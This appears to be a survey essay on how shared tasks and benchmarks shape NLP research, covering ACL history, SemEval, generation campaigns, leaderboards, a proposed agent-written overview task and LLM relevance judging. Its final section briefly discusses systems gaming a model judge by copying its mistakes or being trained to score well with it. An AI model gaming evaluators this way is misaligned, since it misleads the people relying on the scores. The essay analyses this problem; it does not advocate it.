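Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, traced how authors moved between topics. They used a program to sort papers from ACL's archive into topics by vocabulary, then counted how many people wrote on each pair of topics in each year from 1980 to 2008. Years with similar counts fell into four periods. The second, 1989 to 1994, coincided with two series of US government evaluations, the Message Understanding Conference and ATIS, which tested systems that answered spoken questions about flights. Researchers could attend the Message Understanding Conference only if they entered its evaluation. DARPA, the US defence research agency, strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to attend the workshops where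 the ATIS teams reported.

When the evaluations ended, the field largely stopped publishing on their topics. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989, 25 were speech recognition researchers. After the evaluations, 16 of them never published at an ACL conference again, and the other nine stayed, mostly by moving from speech to text. The share of authors who continued from one three-year period to the next jumped during the evaluations, then fell, but stayed above its earlier level.

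This is good evidence of redirection, because people arrived and left with the campaigns. It is weaker evidence that the evaluations themselves caused it, because grants, compulsory evaluation and new workshops came together, and Anderson and colleagues attribute the jump in continuing authors to the funding. Some of the speech researchers may also have changed where they published more than what they studied, since the archive probably includes the papers from DARPA's workshops. Anderson and colleagues write that a large percentage of these newcomers remained, but only nine of 25 did.

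One effect lasted after the funding ended. Authors who had worked on the Message Understanding Conference were the first to move into named entity recognition (finding names of people and places in text), which became a standard research topic. The study's data end a year after generation's first shared task, so they cannot show whether generation would have responded in the same way.

### Several methods, then one

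Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that evaluation by a single score helped narrow AI research as a whole. They draw on interviews, archives and estimates of how much researchers published on each family of methods from 1993 to 2018.

Shared tasks can redirect research, as a speech recognition contest run by DARPA in 1987 shows. It set a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but to everyone's surprise the statistical model won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams invited, it won decisively. The winner of a DARPA contest received the grant, but every team had to share its methods. The contests probably changed people's minds, since years of theoretical argument had not settled the matter.

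The range of methods did not narrow for another 25 years. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular first, then support vector machines in the mid-1990s, then another family of Bayesian models in the 2000s, and neural networks competed throughout. According to Koch and Peterson, methods stayed varied because reviewers and theorists still valued qualities such as simplicity and learning from few examples, and because the methods were about equally accurate with the data and computers of the time.

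In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Work on neural networks multiplied from 2013. Work on other methods continued at about the same rate, so it shrank as a share of the growing field.

Koch and Peterson explain how scores can cause this. If reviewers judge a paper by whether it beats the best published result, the safest project is a small change to the current best system. But researchers had competed for scores since 1987 without abandoning the other methods, so competition alone was not enough. Koch and Peterson also name other causes. AlexNet depended on graphics processors and 1.3 million labelled images, and companies such as Google and Facebook then had the money and data to build larger networks. Their evidence best supports the limited claim that shared scores speed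 up concentration once one method has pulled ahead. The dates cannot show how much slower concentration would have been without shared scores.

A field's research methods may also affect how much it uses benchmarks. Koch and Peterson expect sciences that adopt deep learning to rely more on benchmarks, because nobody can inspect the models' reasoning directly. A study that found both in the same field could easily conclude, wrongly, that the benchmarks had led to the deep learning.

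Concentrating on one method is a loss only if the neglected methods had something to offer. Koch and Peterson themselves think AI made its most dramatic progress largely because it accepted narrow goals set from outside. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* goes further and credits public test sets with making machine learning what it is: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." The drawbacks Koch and Peterson list mostly concern qualities that the scores left out, such as energy use and how well people can understand a model.

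### SemEval as leader or follower

The SemEval study by Wysocki and colleagues also found that, by 2019, papers outside the SemEval proceedings had cited the organisers' task descriptions 6,958 times, about eight times as often as papers inside them. Sentiment analysis received 41% of the outside citations and semantic analysis 35%.

Wysocki and colleagues regard this as proof of SemEval's impact on the field. It shows that many outsiders found the tasks worth citing, probably often because they used the data, but not what those researchers would have worked on otherwise. The shares were almost the same inside and outside SemEval, which one would expect whether the campaign set the field's interests or merely reflected them.

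SemEval's winning methods seem mostly to have followed trends in AI research. In its sentiment analysis tasks, most of the best systems used older kinds of machine learning from 2013 to 2016 and deep learning from 2017 to 2019. Koch and Peterson date the surge of neural network research to 2013, so the winning methods at SemEval changed about four years after AI research in general. Neural networks may just have taken longer to work well on short texts. Support vector machines still beat deep learning in some tasks in 2018 and 2019, long after they had gone out of fashion. A shared task can therefore also protect an unfashionable method, because reviewers cannot easily dismiss a winning result.

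The tasks themselves provide better evidence of narrowing. SemEval averaged five semantic analysis tasks a year from 2012 to 2017, but had two a year in 2018 and 2019. Languages other than English appeared ten times in 2016 and 14 times in 2017, then five times in 2018 and three in 2019. Two thirds of the rarely used metrics date from 2015 to 2017. In all 96 tasks, organisers used human judgement as a measure only twice.

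Wysocki and colleagues think that ready-made deep learning software probably reduced this variety. Two years is a short period, though, and some of the missing work may have moved elsewhere, as translation had moved to WMT. They also argue that teaching newcomers was crowding out research at SemEval, and recommend that organisers label each task as meant for teaching or for research. This seems sensible, since a task that many students enter can then be a success without being mistaken for a research priority.

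### What happened in generation

The clearest sign that shared tasks have influenced language generation is that researchers kept using the data after the campaigns ended. They used the E2E restaurant records to study omitted facts and repetitive wording. A later study of referring expressions used WebNLG's data, and the 2024 GEM task took records from it. Such data also come with published scores for comparison, which makes them attractive even when data on another subject would suit the research question better.

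Walker was already collecting ratings of restaurant recommendations before generation had any shared tasks, so E2E's choice of restaurants partly reflected existing work. To show that E2E and WebNLG narrowed research, someone would have to count the data-to-text papers that used them each year and check whether work on other subjects, such as weather or medicine, declined. A high count would not be enough, because although some of those researchers might otherwise have built new data sets, others might never have worked on generation at all.

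Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers from ACL's archive for words related to evaluation. Before 1990 most generation papers reported no evaluation. Now nearly all report some, and the use of human evaluation has been broadly stable for the past decade. This counts against McCoy's fear in 2007 that a successful campaign would drive out every evaluation method except one fast metric. However, the use of language models as judges has spread quickly since 2023, and a substantial share of papers use them without checking them against human judgments. A keyword search also cannot show whether a human evaluation was done well.

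The same study illustrates why timing is weak evidence. Faithfulness, meaning whether a text sticks to its input, has been the fastest-rising criterion since 2020, after almost 15 years of decline. The E2E challenge had exposed omitted and invented facts in 2017, which could explain the rise, but Schmidtová and colleagues link it to research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, which grew in the same years. Checking whether the papers that revived the criterion cite E2E or WebNLG would help separate the two explanations.

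### Contest or exchange

How much a campaign narrows research also depends on whether people read about all the systems or look only at the ranking. Those who look only at the ranking will tend to copy the winner and may miss a good idea from a team that finished tenth.

Rankings have attracted much of the attention. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace how competition became central to benchmarking, partly through the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use microeconomics to explain what rankings reward, treating leaderboards and users of language technology as consumers who value different things. Suppose one system is right 91.0% of the time and needs a large server, and another is right 90.8% of the time and runs on a phone. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks the first higher,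 though many users would be better off with the second. Teams that want to lead the ranking therefore have little reason to build the second.

As a remedy, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards also report model size, energy use and speed. Shared tasks can also score systems on these measures, as WMT's compression task did with speed and memory. Data cleaning is harder to add. Reiter (2022) complains that most leaderboards leave it out, although it often matters more than the choice of model in real applications.

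Webis takes a different view in its announcement of the *Agent in the Loop* task, describing a shared task as a structured dialogue among experts, with the task description, system papers and overview paper as successive turns. In this view, the main product is the written record, and the ranking is one piece of evidence within it. An overview paper resembles a review article, except that common data and evaluation made the systems it covers comparable in advance. Its writers can translate the teams' differing terms into one vocabulary and look for patterns that no single team could find.

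The comparison of reranking systems in the E2E challenge is an example of such a pattern. Another comes from a 2025 contest for AI agents that diagnose faults in industrial equipment, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) reanalysed in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. They found that:

- One component was meant to count for 10% of the score but could add at most 0.05 points, because it ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place.
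- When they varied that scale and the weights of the two tracks in 80 combinations, the official winner came first in only 44% of them.
- The best systems in the execution track gained from better fallbacks, output cleaning and control of what the model read, rather than from a new design.

The final ranking contains none of this information. Patel and colleagues also conclude, from a correlation of −0.13, that scores on the public tasks in that track carried no information about scores on the hidden ones. That is too strong, because a result from only 13 teams does not rule out a modest positive correlation.

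Webis complains that many shared tasks are now reduced to their leaderboards, and cites Ethayarajh and Jurafsky. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's examples include GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with no closing date or overview paper. Their criticism applies to a shared task only to the extent that readers ignore its overview paper.

### When the teams rely on the same model

An exchange among experts is most useful if they have worked independently. Webis worries that teams' work will become more alike if they all ask the same AI for ideas. The teams would still submit separate systems, but the comparison would cover fewer ideas.

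Statistics gives a rough sense of how much this could matter. Suppose 20 teams test whether a method improves the river notices, and a reader averages their results. If the errors of any two teams have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ results is only as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With no correlation, the 20 results count in full. A correlation of 0.1 reduces them to the equivalent of about seven, and a correlation of 0.5 to about two. Adding more teams hardly helps in the last case, because even an unlimited number would be worth only two.

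Nobody knows the correlation in real campaigns. *Beyond Free-Form Generation*, the November 2026 study of competitive systems, gives some idea of how similar the systems' designs are. Its shared-task sample covers SemEval, TREC and WMT from 2023 to 2025. Of the 76 systems, 42 used a language model that writes text word by word. Of the 20 entered in generation tasks, 17 combined free writing with a more restricted step, such as scoring or ranking candidate texts, and the other three only wrote freely. In the Kaggle contests, 18 of 55 comparable systems combined the two.

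The shared-task teams had therefore largely settled on one broad design, in which a model writes text and something else checks it or chooses between versions. This is weak evidence that designs have narrowed, because the study has no comparable figures for earlier years and E2E teams were already reranking their texts in 2017. The gap between shared tasks and Kaggle may also come partly from documentation, since system papers are more likely than Kaggle posts to describe intermediate steps.

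The study also found variety within the broad labels. In one Kaggle contest, on matching students' wrong answers to misconceptions, 21 systems with such models combined their outputs in five different ways, so using the same kind of model does not force teams into the same design. But the categories describe how a system is built, not where the idea came from, so they cannot show whether the teams had asked the same assistant for advice.

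Organisers could find out more by asking teams how they used generative AI. In 2026, the organisers of the first edition of UniAgent, the series that includes Webis's proposal, told teams to keep a "Declaration on Generative AI" section in their papers. If teams name the model and describe what it did, an overview paper could compare those that got their ideas from a model with those that did not.

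### An agent as the author of the overview

The *Agent in the Loop* task would test whether AI agents can do the organisers' part of the exchange. It is still a UniAgent proposal for the 2027 generation conference, and its dates are provisional. An agent would receive the teams' papers, code, outputs and scores from another shared task, and produce three parts of an overview:

1. a summary of each team's approach in common terms
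2. a table comparing the approaches
3. an analysis of the results

Webis plans to train and test agents on material from existing series such as SemEval, and to run the final test on campaigns whose papers are not yet public. Programs would compare each agent's text with what the human organisers wrote. The organisers would then check the agent's text against the teams' papers, and outside assessors would compare the two versions without knowing which was which. Webis calls the human text a reference rather than a gold standard because other organisers could reasonably choose different terms and emphasis.

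Agents could improve on some overviews. For example, a program could have caught the conflicting team counts in the overview of the 2026 SemEval sentiment task. But agents may get less practice at this than the test requires, because the development corpus leaves out the teams' outputs.

Judgement is harder than counting. In Webis's own example, Team A scores 0.75 and takes 15 seconds, while Team B scores 0.76 and takes 90. The sample analysis describes Team A's approach as superior because it is faster, which is reasonable if the reader needs quick answers but wrong if accuracy matters most. Human organisers also make such judgements in their overviews, but readers know who made them and can challenge them at the workshop.

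The planned evaluation is better at detecting faithful summaries than new insights. An agent that reproduces what the organisers wrote will score well on the automatic measures, but one that finds a pattern they missed will get credit only if a human assessor recognises it. Webis therefore asks the organisers to look for useful relationships that their own text left out. Their answers would be the most interesting result of the task, because they would show whether an agent can add to the exchange as well as record it.

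### Would cheap judgements end shared tasks?

In 2024, Alaofi and colleagues speculated that generative models might end shared tasks in information retrieval, basing their argument on the cost of human judgements. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) reports that for 50 topics at TREC's eighth conference, assessors judged more than 86,000 documents in over 700 hours, for about $15,000. A well-funded group could have paid that alone, at roughly 17 cents a document. It would have had more difficulty obtaining the 129 participating systems whose results determined which documents to judge.

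The main objection in Soboroff's (2024) reply from inside TREC, *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, is that whatever supplies the answers also limits what the test can measure. Suppose a model labels documents correctly 90% of the time. A search system that agrees with the model on everything, including its mistakes, will get a perfect score, while a flawless system will lose marks wherever the model was wrong, so the test measures similarity to the model. Human answers also impose a limit, as Soboroff acknowledges, but the test was meant to measure agreement with human judgement.

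Soboroff had met a similar problem in 2001, in an experiment that chose documents at random from those the systems had returned and labelled them as relevant. This ranked the best systems among the worst. Many systems usually find the same relevant documents. At TREC's eighth conference, an average of 11 systems returned each relevant document, against three for each non-relevant one. Under random labels, systems therefore scored well for returning the same documents as everybody else, and the best systems lost marks for finding documents that the others had missed.

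Alaofi and colleagues anticipate the charge of circularity and suggest using a slow, expensive model to test fast ones, for example to measure how much quality a search engine loses by answering in 100 milliseconds instead of 500. This works as long as the judge is clearly better than the systems it tests, so it is least useful for testing the strongest systems. They also accept that researchers need human data to check whether the models behave like real users, and that generating fresh labels for every test would undermine the idea of a stable, shared test collection.

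Researchers dispute whether the evidence shows that models can replace human assessors. A preliminary analysis of TREC's 2024 results implied that they can, but *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) replies that this claim "does not withstand scrutiny" and that researchers had reached the opposite conclusion from similar evidence nearly two years earlier.

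In generation the threat is different, because human judges usually rate the texts directly instead of preparing an answer key. A system can then score higher than the human reference, as many did at WMT in 2025. Replacing those judges with a model would bring back the limit that Soboroff describes, and would favour systems trained to score well with that model. The model's judgements would also not supply the independent attempts and system papers that an overview depends on. A good enough model could make a campaign unnecessary if its main product is a test set, but the argument is much weaker if its main product is a comparison of many teams' methods.

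Organisers are still starting new campaigns. CLEF, a European evaluation series, has accepted a UniAgent lab for 2027. There is now also a shared task for model judges, TREC Auto-Judge. In its pilot, teams submitted programs that judged the entries from four of TREC's 2025 tracks, and the organisers planned to score each program by how closely its ranking of those entries matched the official one. Such a test needs rankings that do not come from model judges, so it can continue only while some campaigns keep paying people to judge.
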